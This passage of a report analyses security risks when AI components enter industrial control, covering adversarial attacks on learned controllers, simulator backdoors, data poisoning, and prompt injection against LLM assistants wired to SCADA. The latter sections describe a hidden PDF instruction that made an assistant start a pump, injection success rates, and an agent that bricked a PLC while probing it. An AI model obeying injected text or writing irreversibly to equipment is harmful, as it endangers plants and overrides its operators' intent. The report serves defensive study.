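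Random tests are a poor way to find weaknesses in learned controllers. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), Xiong, Zhu and colleagues made small changes to the physical state of simulated machines, such as an aircraft's position in turbulence, and checked whether the controller then broke a safety limit. On a model of an F-16, random changes caused violations in 0.01% of cases, while changes found by a targeted search caused them in 2.60%. For one walking robot, the figures were 0.90% and 14.54%.

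### False voltages on a power grid

The most useful recent experiment on false readings is in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026). Chung and Zhang added 20 solar installations to the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard model of a local electricity grid, and trained a controller for it. Every simulated hour, the controller chose settings for inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries to keep the voltage at each connection point, or bus, within 5% of the nominal value while wasting little power.

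The attacker knew the controller's inner workings and could falsify every voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value. The attacker used this knowledge to calculate which way to shift each reading so that the controller would choose a bad action. A simple version of the attack did this in one step, and a stronger one refined the false readings in 20 small steps. Over 1,200 simulated hours, the ordinary controller allowed 650 voltage violations with no attack, 3,000 under the one-step attack and 5,437 under the 20-step attack.

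The stronger attack caused far more violations than the one-step attack, even though it altered the readings less. It pushed 44% of the falsified readings to the permitted maximum, compared with 92% for the one-step attack. But the controller's average reward fell further under the one-step attack, to −23.3 compared with −20.0. A plant that monitors only the reward could therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

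Chung and Zhang then used adversarial training, which includes attacks in training so that the controller learns to cope with them. After the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, they applied attacks with a probability of one half. The table gives the violations over the same number of test hours.

| How the controller was trained | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 3,000 | 5,437 |
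| With one-step attacks | 0 | 257 |
| With 20-step attacks | 0 | 0 |

A controller trained against the weaker attack was still vulnerable to the stronger one. Training against the stronger attack gave full protection, but the resulting controller switched equipment about 40% more often under the one-step attack than under the attack it had trained on. On a real grid, this extra switching would wear out some devices sooner.

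The zeros are impressive, but the ordinary controller was a weak baseline. It learned more slowly than the other two and allowed hundreds of violations even without an attack. Both adversarially trained controllers also earned slightly higher rewards in normal operation, so part of the improvement may come from more varied training. The test attacks used the same 10% limit as the training. The experiment shows that false readings can badly mislead a learned controller and that training can help. Chung and Zhang did not give the same readings to a conventional controller, so the experiment does not show whether a learned controller is worse than the one it would replace.

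An earlier paper, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), found that false grid data led a learned controller to overload a line for more than eight hours in 24-hour tests.

Most published attacks assume an attacker who knows or controls more than a real one probably would. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) reviews attacks on learned traffic signals and finds that most assume full access to the controller's internals, the reward or the complete traffic state, or control of many coordinated vehicles. An intruder at a water company is unlikely to start with a copy of the controller's neural network, although they could steal one from the vendor.

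Adversarial training also has to use attacks of the right strength. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible, so the controller learns nothing, while weak attacks don't make it robust.

### Altered and blocked commands

An attacker can also leave the readings alone and change the command on its way to the valve. If d is the number of percentage points added to every command, the tank's equation becomes

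x(t+1) = x(t) + b·(−Kx(t) + d)

and the level settles at x = d/K. Adding 10 points raises the water by 0.2 metres. A higher K makes the error smaller, and the extra term for lasting errors can remove it, because the PLC still sees the true level and works against the attacker. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the same point about learned controllers: one that sees the true state tends to correct the disturbance at the next step.

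This correction is not always enough. In simulated navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues trained a second program to alter a controller's commands and steer its vehicle to the wrong destination. The second program needed only the controller's outputs and the distance to that destination, and it did better with these alone than when it also saw the sensor data. Adversarial training halved the rate of successful attacks.

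Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, ran a similar test on a simulated lunar lander. The attack cut the average reward from 2.21 to 0.74, where a score below 1 meant the lander had crashed or flown out of the frame. After adversarial training, the controller scored 2.39 under attack and still 2.21 without one. But another controller, trained on a variant of the attack that spread the disturbance more evenly over the engines, scored only 1.74 without an attack. A plant controller with a similar loss would perform worse in daily operation, even if it were never attacked.

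Blocking commands can be as effective as altering them. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to jam a control link at the moments when a few lost messages would do the most harm. In simulations of a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone, the program attacked three learned controllers and one conventional controller per machine, and it caused a crash in every trial. Timing mattered a great deal, since jamming at regular intervals failed against the pendulum's conventional controller in 97% of trials.

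This is one of the few tests to include both learned and conventional controllers, and the conventional one failed too. However, a balancing pole falls within moments of losing its control signal, whereas a tank whose valve holds its last position may remain safe for hours.

### Tampering before the controller reaches the plant

The reward function is the easiest part of the training to corrupt. For the tank's reward, the best constant level is

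level = 2 − c/2

With c at 0.1, the controller learns to keep the water at 1.95 metres. If someone changes c to 1, it learns to keep the water at 1.5 metres and still earns an excellent score. Engineers who check the level as well as the score should notice the change. The behaviour review at ENEOS could probably have caught an error this obvious, but perhaps not one that appeared only under rare conditions.

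An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input sets off. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who supplies the simulator can do this without seeing or changing the reward. On the tank, for example, the simulator might add a trigger pattern to the readings in about 1% of training steps. If the controller responds by closing the valve, the simulation carries on as if the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the controller's next few commands and moves the valve at random, which lowers the reward. The controller learns to close the valve in response to the trigger, and otherwise learns its normal job.

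Rathbun and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen action 92 to 99% of the time, while normal performance stayed close to that of clean controllers. The backdoor also worked on two real robots. One accelerated into a collision at an intersection, and the other turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying.

Two older methods that tamper with the reward did much worse on the simulated robots: one succeeded 20 to 66% of the time and the other 0 to 8%. In video games, where the controller picks from a short list of actions, the same methods succeeded 88 to 100% of the time. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both methods to continuous movements, so the low figures may partly reflect their adaptation. Many valves move continuously, but some industrial controllers, such as Chung and Zhang's grid controller, choose between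 fixed steps.

None of these tasks was an industrial process, and in the tests on simulated robots the trigger was an artificial extra input. In a plant, the attacker would have to hide the trigger in realistic readings and later find a way to produce those readings. But a long trial offers little protection, because a controller could run for 840 hours, or four years, without revealing a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the buyer can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss tampering. Common training methods deliberately add random disturbances, and tampering can look much like them.

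A plant can avoid an outside simulator by designing its controller directly from its own records, but then it has to trust the records. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, prove how badly that can go. Their attacker rewrites the recorded states of a system without knowing its equations or how the engineer will design the controller. On the tank, the false records could make

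x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) look like x(t+1) = −x(t) + b·u(t)

The engineer looks for a K that makes errors shrink in the second equation. With u = −Kx, each error is multiplied by −1 − bK, which must lie between −1 and 1, so bK must lie between −2 and 0. In the real tank, each error is multiplied by 1 − bK, which then lies between 1 and 3, so every controller that passes the engineer's check makes errors grow. If the engineer chooses K so that bK = −1, errors vanish in one step in the second equation, but in the real tank they double every hour, and an error of one centimetre grows to 32 centimetres after five hours.

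Digge and colleagues prove the general result for any linear controller that uses the full state of a linear system. The attacker has to shift the apparent behaviour by at least 2, as in the tank example, where the coefficient of x goes from 1 to −1. With a smaller shift, the engineer might still choose a stable controller. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with four state variables, the design software reported success, but the real process diverged.

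On the tank, this attack would be easy to notice. The false records would show the water jumping from ten centimetres above the setpoint to ten below it while the valve did not move, and the resulting controller would open the valve when the tank was too full. A reactor with four interacting variables is harder to judge by eye, but its false record moved far from the true one within a few steps, so comparing it with an independent copy would expose the attack. The design method is vulnerable even though it contains no neural network, because the engineer relies on the data and skips the physical model that would have shown them to be absurd.

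### What an output limit buys

ENEOS placed rule-based limits on its controller's outputs and kept the existing alarms and interlocks active. An output limit works even if nobody understands the network, because it restricts each command regardless of how the network produced it.

Suppose the water company lets a learned controller move the valve by at most 10 percentage points from the opening that balances demand. With b at 0.01, the level can then change by at most 0.1 metres an hour. If the company needs at least 1.2 metres in the tank for firefighting, the margin below the normal two metres is 0.8 metres, and the worst possible sequence of commands uses it up in

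0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 hours

Every command in that sequence is within the limit. The limit slows the water, but neither it nor the overflow switch stops the water at 1.2 metres.

An attacker can also make those eight hours look normal. With the PLC formula, a reading of 2.2 metres produces exactly the maximum reduction of 10 points. As the true level falls by 0.1 metres an hour, the attacker increases the false part of the reading by the same amount, so the screen shows a steady 2.2 metres. A learned controller with a steeper response might give the same command at a reading of 2.02 metres, which looks even more normal. A false demand forecast might also lead it to give that command, but the screen would then show the true level falling, and an ordinary low-level alarm could catch it.

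Eight hours is enough only if a worker visits the tank in that time, which nobody would do overnight if the site is unattended from ten at night until six in the morning. A separate level switch at 1.5 metres that returns control to the PLC would act after five hours, with 0.3 metres still in reserve. The PLC would also need a reading that the attacker could not alter, or it would go on draining the tank.

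Tighter limits slow an attacker but leave the controller less able to respond to changes in demand. If the company sets the limit around a fixed opening of 40%, the valve might open to 50% at most. If demand then rises until the tank needs an opening of 55%, the level falls by 5 centimetres an hour with no attacker involved, and the same margin runs out in 16 hours. Halving the permitted movement would double the time an attacker needs, but the tank would run low after smaller increases in demand.

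The extra time also helps only if staff recognise what is happening. In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), an attacker closed a feed valve in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, and the plant shut down hours later because the liquid level in one vessel had fallen too low. The feed's flow meter readings were almost identical to those from an ordinary loss of supply.

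## Language-model assistants and agents connected to plant systems

Vendors and plants have begun to connect language models to the software that programs PLCs and to the systems that command them. Because these models take in text, an attacker may need only a sentence to mislead one, whereas misleading a learned controller requires finding numerical inputs that work.

### What vendors and plants now connect

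Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, an assistant that works inside TIA Portal, the company's programming environment for its controllers. According to Siemens, the agent writes PLC code, draws operator screens and configures devices, then checks its work against the project's requirements before an engineer reviews it. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot, and Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) dates the general release to 20 April 2026. CODESYS, whose programming software supports many brands of PLC, offers a connection that lets a model read and change an engineer's open project directly.

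Some assistants work with running machines. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes one that monitors process values and log files, ranks alarms and gives service staff step-by-step instructions. Industry EMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems* describes a 2026 trade-fair exhibit in which the same assistant turned spoken instructions into movements of a robot that played chess against visitors.

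The CODESYS and Beckhoff products both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. MCP gives a model a standard way to call tools, whatever equipment is behind them. If the water company connected an assistant to the tank, a conversation would go like this:

1. A small program called an MCP server sends the assistant a list of tools with a description of each. One tool reads the level and another changes the setpoint.
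2. The assistant combines this list with the engineer's question and passes the whole text to the model.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The assistant forwards the request to the MCP server, which passes it on to the SCADA system.
4. The assistant adds the result to the text and returns everything to the model, which either answers the engineer or requests another tool.

Engineers who connect a model to plant systems often use a general office assistant. Inductive Automation, which makes the Ignition SCADA software, released a trial MCP module in February 2026 and surveyed the people who downloaded it. *MCP Module Early Access* reports that about 75% used Claude Desktop, an app that people also use for email and documents. About 80% used the module to help develop projects. These were early adopters, so the survey does not show how common such connections are. For now,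 users write their own tools as scripts, and the example configuration gives the model access to every tool in a project. Inductive Automation plans to release a full version with some ready-made tools in February 2027.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *IndustriConnect*, built MCP adapters for ten industrial protocols and tested three, including the Modbus adapter, on simulated equipment. All 480 normal runs succeeded, and all 210 runs with deliberate mistakes produced a clear error message. No language model took part, so the tests show only that the connections work. Xavier and colleagues note that the adapters run every request with the same privileges, whoever made it, and keep no audit log. Both gaps are inherited risks, much like the missing authentication in Modbus itself. The new risk, which Xavier and colleagues also acknowledge, is that prompt injection could trigger a write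 to the equipment.

### Why prompt injection works

Programmers can keep instructions and data apart in a database. The program sends the command first and the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. This stops SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains that a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. That text includes the engineer's question, the tool descriptions and the contents of an email. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still follow instructions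 in the outside text.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a reporting program at the water company can write to any folder on the historian. A clerk who is only allowed to order reports asks it to save one under the name of the model's training set, and the program overwrites the training set, which the clerk had no permission to do. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions instead of its own.

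That fix depends on knowing who made the request. When an assistant has read an engineer's question, a vendor's manual and a stranger's email, its next tool request may result from any of them, but the SCADA system receives only the engineer's login. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow.

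### A salary letter that started a pump

In July 2025 a security researcher writing as veganmosfet demonstrated such an attack in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*. The researcher connected Claude Desktop, running the Claude Sonnet 4 model, to a mock-up of Siemens's WinCC SCADA system through an open-source MCP server. In the scenario, an engineer who uses the assistant for both plant work and email receives a message with a PDF attached and asks for a summary. The PDF's visible text is a request for a salary review, but the file also contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to switch on a pump.

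Claude summarised the letter and switched on the pump. No confirmation request appeared because the engineer had earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of action. The damaged machines in the story are fictional, but the mock SCADA system did receive the command. According to veganmosfet, the MCP server had no bug. The email's sender had no access to the SCADA system and did not need it, because the assistant acted with the engineer's permissions.

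Two follow-ups in November 2025 tested whether this was a weakness of one model. The first, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* by veganmosfet, used a simple agent that could fetch web pages and control a mock SCADA system. The agent's standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands, and the write tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. When the user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, all six models tested switched on the pump. They ranged from Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The same hidden text worked on all four open models, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed specially written text, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

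The second test, described in *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, used n8n, a tool for building automated workflows with little programming. When the model GLM-4.6 encountered a simple hidden instruction, it correctly asked the user for confirmation. GPT-5 again switched on the pump after a more elaborate attack.

These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The researcher reports successes without counting failed attempts, and the home-made agent never prompted for permission. The hidden text in the follow-up experiments also named the pump's control point, which an outsider would first have to learn.

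### How often injection succeeds

In 2026, several developers and researchers published success rates for prompt-injection attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make agents do something harmful without revealing it in the final answer. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark that covers both older and newer models. The other figures in the table come from developers' own tests, as reported by VentureBeat, TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026) and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*).

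| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 leading models | Public competition, 272,000 attempts | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| Older and newer models | Benchmark without added defences | 19.6% on average | *INFUSE* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
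| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside content | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

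Newer models are harder to attack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. But the success rate against the same model can be 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another, so plant operators cannot rely on a single published rate.

Repeated attempts matter in a plant because an attacker can send many emails or leave many maintenance notes. For Opus 4.6, if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

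1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ = 86%

The measured rate was lower than this even after 200 attempts, so the attempts cannot have been independent. Some attacks probably work repeatedly while others almost never do. Attackers therefore benefit from refining their text, but doing so also gives defenders a chance to notice them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

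The result also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A low success rate for human attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists another AI.

None of these tests used plant equipment. A plant may also run a weaker model than the ones in the table, because a company that wants to keep its engineering data on site may choose a small open model for its own server. In veganmosfet's experiments, the small models were the easiest to fool.

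### Controller code that passes its checks

Code written by an engineering assistant will run in the live process, even if the assistant itself never touches that process. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested programs generated for 301 PLC tasks by eight models using four generation methods. Each program was compared with a reference program after every scan (one pass through the PLC's cycle). Of 9,632 results, 84% compiled into runnable programs, but only 72% behaved correctly. With direct generation, the share of correct programs fell from 87% for the shortest tasks to 49% for the longest.

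Some of the errors were brief. In one example, a program had to shift a row of four bits by one place but copied the first bit into all four. A reset two scans later restored the correct values, so the program finished with the right answer. Chen and colleagues examined 157 failures in which the program ran but produced wrong outputs. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. On a real machine, a wrong output that lasts two scans may be harmless, but it may also start a motor.

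A program can give its commands in the right order and still fail because equipment needs time to respond. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, describe a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece. To catch such errors, they connected generated programs to simulated equipment and ran 100 tasks under 473 combinations of task and operating conditions.

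GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs had to share equipment. On hard motion-control tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. All programs first went through a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs, and 37% of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed it still failed the task or broke a safety rule. A real plant would do more checks before installing a program, and the simulator has not been compared with physical machines. The result is still a good reason to test generated code against a model of the process.

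Kim and colleagues also tried four published methods in which a model generates code and then verifies it. None improved results consistently across the tasks. In one case, a program that had to release a workpiece onto a receiving device waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before letting go, so nothing moved. The program still passed verification because the formal properties that the method had generated to check it contained the same misunderstanding.

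The Siemens product also evaluates its own work before an engineer sees it. Siemens does not describe the checks in enough detail to show whether they could share an error with the code. An engineer can reduce that risk by writing the tests separately, but the speed of these tools makes that harder. Siemens says its agent works two to five times faster than manual methods. If a program used to take ten hours to write and two to review, a fivefold speedup in writing makes review half of the work, and so an obvious place to save time.

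A reviewer may also approve code that is correct for the wrong equipment. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) deals with generated PLC code that uses a real software library meant for another vendor's controller. Such code would pass a check that only confirms the library exists.

Planted faults are harder to find than mistakes because an attacker can design them to stay hidden. The attacker might plant one through prompt injection, for instance in a code example the assistant reads, or by poisoning the model that writes the code. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes malicious PLC logic that does nothing until a particular condition occurs, as in the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged centrifuges. Such logic can pass commissioning tests and short simulations. If a fault in the tank's program acts on one random day of the year, a 30-day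 test has an 8% chance of including that day, and an attacker would choose a day outside the test. The paper instead uses formal verification, which searches mathematically for conditions that could trigger the fault.

*Poison with Style* (2026) used Meta's CodeShield, an automatic scanner, to check code from poisoned models that write general software. The scanner found none of the planted flaws of three types and 75% of those of a fourth. These were common software flaws, such as failing to check a user's input, so the detection rates do not carry over to PLC code. A program that drains the tank at night may contain no software flaw, because a harmful instruction can be written correctly.

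### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also damage equipment while doing what its user asked. In September 2026 Forescout described an experiment in which its researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO controller to another. The adapted attack worked after a lot of human help, so the researchers asked for a more capable version, and Claude tried a series of test programs on the real device. One of them wrote to memory linked to the controller's permanent storage, and the controller never worked again.

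Forescout's researchers had authorised the work, so this was an accident, not an agent turning against its users. They conclude that the more immediate danger is an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system. The experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion. It was attack research on a device whose memory the agent had to explore by trial and error, whereas a plant's assistant would normally use tools that write to named values. It also produced only one accident on one PLC, so it can't show how often such accidents happen. Assistants that configure devices are closer to this situation, because some configuration mistakes are difficult to reverse.

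Ordinary tools also allow simpler errors, such as writing a value in the wrong unit. The Modbus adapter that Xavier and colleagues built rejects any number above 65,535, the largest that a register can hold. Suppose the tank's setpoint register counts in centimetres, so that 200 means two metres. An assistant that uses millimetres by mistake will write 2,000, and the adapter will accept it. The PLC's setpoint is now 20 metres, in a tank that is three metres high. The PLC opens the inlet completely, and only the float switch stops the water, at 2.7 metres.

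A plant limit of 0.5 to 2.6 metres on the setpoint would catch this mistake. It would not catch a value within the limit written to the wrong tank, for example if the engineer asked for 1.4 metres in tank 41 and the assistant wrote it to tank 14. People make such mistakes too, but an assistant with a tool for changing setpoints can repeat one at forty tanks before anyone looks at a screen.

### Read-only access and confirmation prompts

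The safeguards usually proposed are to give the assistant read-only access or to make it ask before every change. Read-only access does prevent the most direct harm. The assistant in the salary-letter demonstration could not have started the pump without a write tool, whatever instructions the PDF contained. The main recommendation from veganmosfet is also read-only access, with the SCADA system itself refusing writes. Some adapters already have writes switched off by default. Glama, a directory of MCP software, lists one for Ignition that does this and warns that switching on live writes can move real equipment.

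Limiting an assistant to read-only access has almost no effect on its ability to search manuals or summarise alarms. A read-only assistant is less useful to the 80% of Ignition's early users who wanted help developing projects, since an assistant that writes PLC code has to save it somewhere. A plant can let the assistant write to a copy of the project without giving it access to the running controllers. The engineer's review then becomes the main protection, and the tests on generated code show how much a quick review could miss.

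Confirmation works best when the requested action makes no sense in context. An engineer who asks for a summary of a salary letter and is then asked to approve starting a pump will probably refuse. In the demonstration, the engineer never saw that request because earlier ones had become tiresome. This part was staged, so it shows what approval fatigue can lead to but not how common it is. Approving requests easily becomes a habit when almost all of them are harmless. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the engineer will approve about 25 working days' worth of harmless requests for each harmful one.

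A plant can reduce the number of prompts by asking only about changes to running equipment. It can also leave routine decisions to software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In *SecureMCP*, Kim and Yoo (2026) tested the second approach on a database of building sensors and network traffic, where a small language model turned users' questions into database queries. They added malicious instructions to the questions, and the model included them in 72.5% of its queries. Access rules outside the model then checked each query, and only 3.4% of the 2,400 attacks were genuine failures of the defence. The instructions came through the user's question, so the test did not cover hidden text in documents. Access rules also cannot stop a harmful action that the user is allowed to take.

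David C recommends a stricter rule that addresses this problem. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email would lose its SCADA tools for the rest of the task. This rule is difficult to apply in a plant because so much useful text comes from outsiders, including equipment manuals and contractors' reports. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* advertises that the company's assistant can connect to a customer's own documents and business systems. If the water company applied the rule strictly, its assistant could read the pump's manual or change the pump's settings, but not both in one task.

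Read-only access and confirmation prompts do not stop a person from acting on an assistant's false advice. Suppose a contractor's report contains hidden text about the tank's inlet valve. The technician asks why the level is falling, and the read-only assistant answers that the valve is sticking and should be isolated for repair. The technician closes the isolating valve by hand. No tool has written anything, so the software has nothing to block, and the log shows a routine repair.

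The advice may also be wrong without an attacker, for example if a model misreads an alarm. In either case, a confirmation prompt would help little, because the technician already believes the explanation and would approve the action. Participants in the public competition had to hide their attacks from the user, and thousands of their attempts succeeded, so a normal-looking answer is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The technician needs a source of information that the assistant cannot influence, such as the position indicator on the valve itself.

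## How inherited and new weaknesses combine into one attack path

An intruder who wants to drain the water company's tank usually has to exploit several weaknesses in sequence. Ghanem gives the example of a reused password, an exposed remote-access device, a badly configured firewall rule and an insecure protocol. Any one of these might be tolerable alone, but together they can open a path from the internet to a controller. An AI component can introduce a weakness that completes such a path, or make an existing weakness easier to exploit.

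### Attack graphs

Security engineers draw these chains as attack graphs. In the simplest kind, each node is a foothold, meaning something the attacker controls or can do, and each edge is a step that exploits a particular weakness to reach another foothold. An attack path is a series of edges from the attacker's starting point to the goal. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) describes a more detailed kind, the logical attack graph, which has separate nodes for facts about the system, attack steps and the privileges each step gives the attacker.

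Without AI, the main path to the tank looks like this:

office network → server in the DMZ → control network → PLC

The firewalls ensure that no edge in the attack graph leads straight from the office network to the control network. A model in the office cloud that chooses the tank's setpoint every hour adds an edge from the office network to the setpoint, because whoever controls the model can change the setpoint without a foothold on any machine in the control layer. An assistant that reads email and can also call SCADA tools adds an edge that starts even further out, with anyone who can email the engineer.

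One extra edge in an attack graph can undo much of the separation between network zones. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) applies its method to a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants, which places a DMZ between an outer and an inner firewall. When both firewalls were configured correctly, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the outer one reached the DMZ but got no further. A single misconfiguration in the inner firewall opened a path to PLCs, and a similar weakness in a network switch extended that path to the zone with the main controllers. A model's return path is deliberate, but it also adds an edge across the inner firewall.

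Useful functions other than AI can also add edges that an older graph lacks. In a testbed experiment in *Safety Graph* (2026), a safety response exposed the engineering workstation, which the attacker then used to corrupt a PLC's pressure setpoint. Earlier models of the system lacked this path because they left out the safety response's effect on the network.

### Old flaws that open the way to the model

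Many published attacks on models begin with an attacker who can already alter the inputs or the training data. Smith and Ingram warn that such academic work often ignores operational conditions and may fail in real situations. But an ordinary software flaw can give an attacker the access these attacks require.

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) wrote the conditions for an attack as rules for an attack graph. Their rule for one type of poisoning has ten conditions. Among other things, the attacker must know what the model is for, have similar data to practise on, and be able to both write to the training data and its labels and send inputs to the finished model. The owner must also keep retraining the model.

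Inherited flaws could create most of these conditions for the tank's sticking-valve model. The vendor already retrains the model from time to time. An intruder who exploits a flaw to write to the historian and the maintenance records can change the data and the labels, and can practice on a training set stolen from the vendor's cloud.

Evasion works in a similar way. If an open database like the one in LogixAI (CVE-2025-9364) stored a model's inputs, an intruder could alter them. The intruder can then use a stolen model file to work out which alterations will succeed. In tests on the WADI water system, this kind of inside knowledge made concealment much more effective.

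A defender can disrupt this attack path by addressing either weakness. A password on the database blocks the route to the model, even though the model remains just as easy to fool. If the database stays open, checking the model's output still reduces what an attacker can gain from access to it.

### New weaknesses that borrow old authority

An attack can also exploit the new weakness first and then an old one. In veganmosfet's pump demonstration, hidden text in a PDF misled the assistant, and the mock SCADA system executed the resulting request because it came with the engineer's permissions.

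Each weakness is much less dangerous alone. Prompt injection in an assistant with no tools produces a bad summary. A PLC that accepts commands from any machine on its network is a serious weakness, but an attacker on the internet must first reach that network. If the assistant can write to the SCADA system, the attacker only has to reach the assistant. The SCADA server then passes the new setpoint to the PLC like any other, and the PLC accepts it without checking where it originated.

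Combining inherited and new weaknesses reduces what an attacker needs to know. A conventional intruder has to find the right server, log in and learn how to use its software. With prompt injection, the attacker works through an AI assistant that is already connected and logged in and can call its tools. The attacker still needs a target, such as the name of a pump's control point, but a tool that lists control points might supply it.

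### A monitor that hides an ordinary intrusion

A learned monitor that only raises alarms gives an intruder no new path to the valve. It can still affect whether an attack succeeds, because many attacks on a physical process take time. Suppose an intruder has reached the tank's PLC by the old path, which involves no AI, and begins to drain the water slowly. If the intruder also sends the monitor false readings that agree with one another, operators see a normal tank and no alarm.

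In Pasikhani and colleagues' experiment, the same delays disturbed the mixing plant and kept the monitors from detecting the attack. The experiment started with the attacker already between the PLC and its remote sensors and valves. The researchers cite known software flaws, a misconfigured switch and a device spliced into the cable as ways to get there, but they did not carry out the break-in.

*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their OT detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better defended in other ways. The gap still gives some idea of how much time an intruder might gain when monitoring fails.

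### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The attacker has already broken into the water company's office network and wants to drain the tank.

- On the old path, the attacker takes over a server in the DMZ (0.2), crosses into the control network (0.1) and gets the PLC to accept a harmful setpoint (0.3).
- On the path through the model, the attacker gains control of the model or its data (0.1) and gets a harmful setpoint past the plant's checks (0.2).

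The attacker has to complete every step of a path, so the probabilities multiply:

old path = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006

path through the model = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Only one of the two paths has to work. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.026

which is about 4.3 times the chance without the model. The steps through the model are not especially easy. They average 0.15, against 0.2 for the old path, but there are only two of them.

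Suppose also that staff used to notice and stop 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The company then installs a learned monitor, staff stop checking for themselves, and an attacker who can fool the monitor is caught only 20% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance of undetected success | Compared with the original plant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 70% caught | 0.0018 | 1 |
| Model writes the setpoint, 70% caught | 0.0078 | 4.3 times |
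| Model writes the setpoint, 20% caught | 0.0207 | 11.5 times |
| Model no longer writes the setpoint, 20% caught | 0.0048 | 2.7 times |

The last row assumes that operators check the model's advice well enough to close that path. Even then, the company is worse off than at the start because its staff now rely on a monitor that an attacker can fool.

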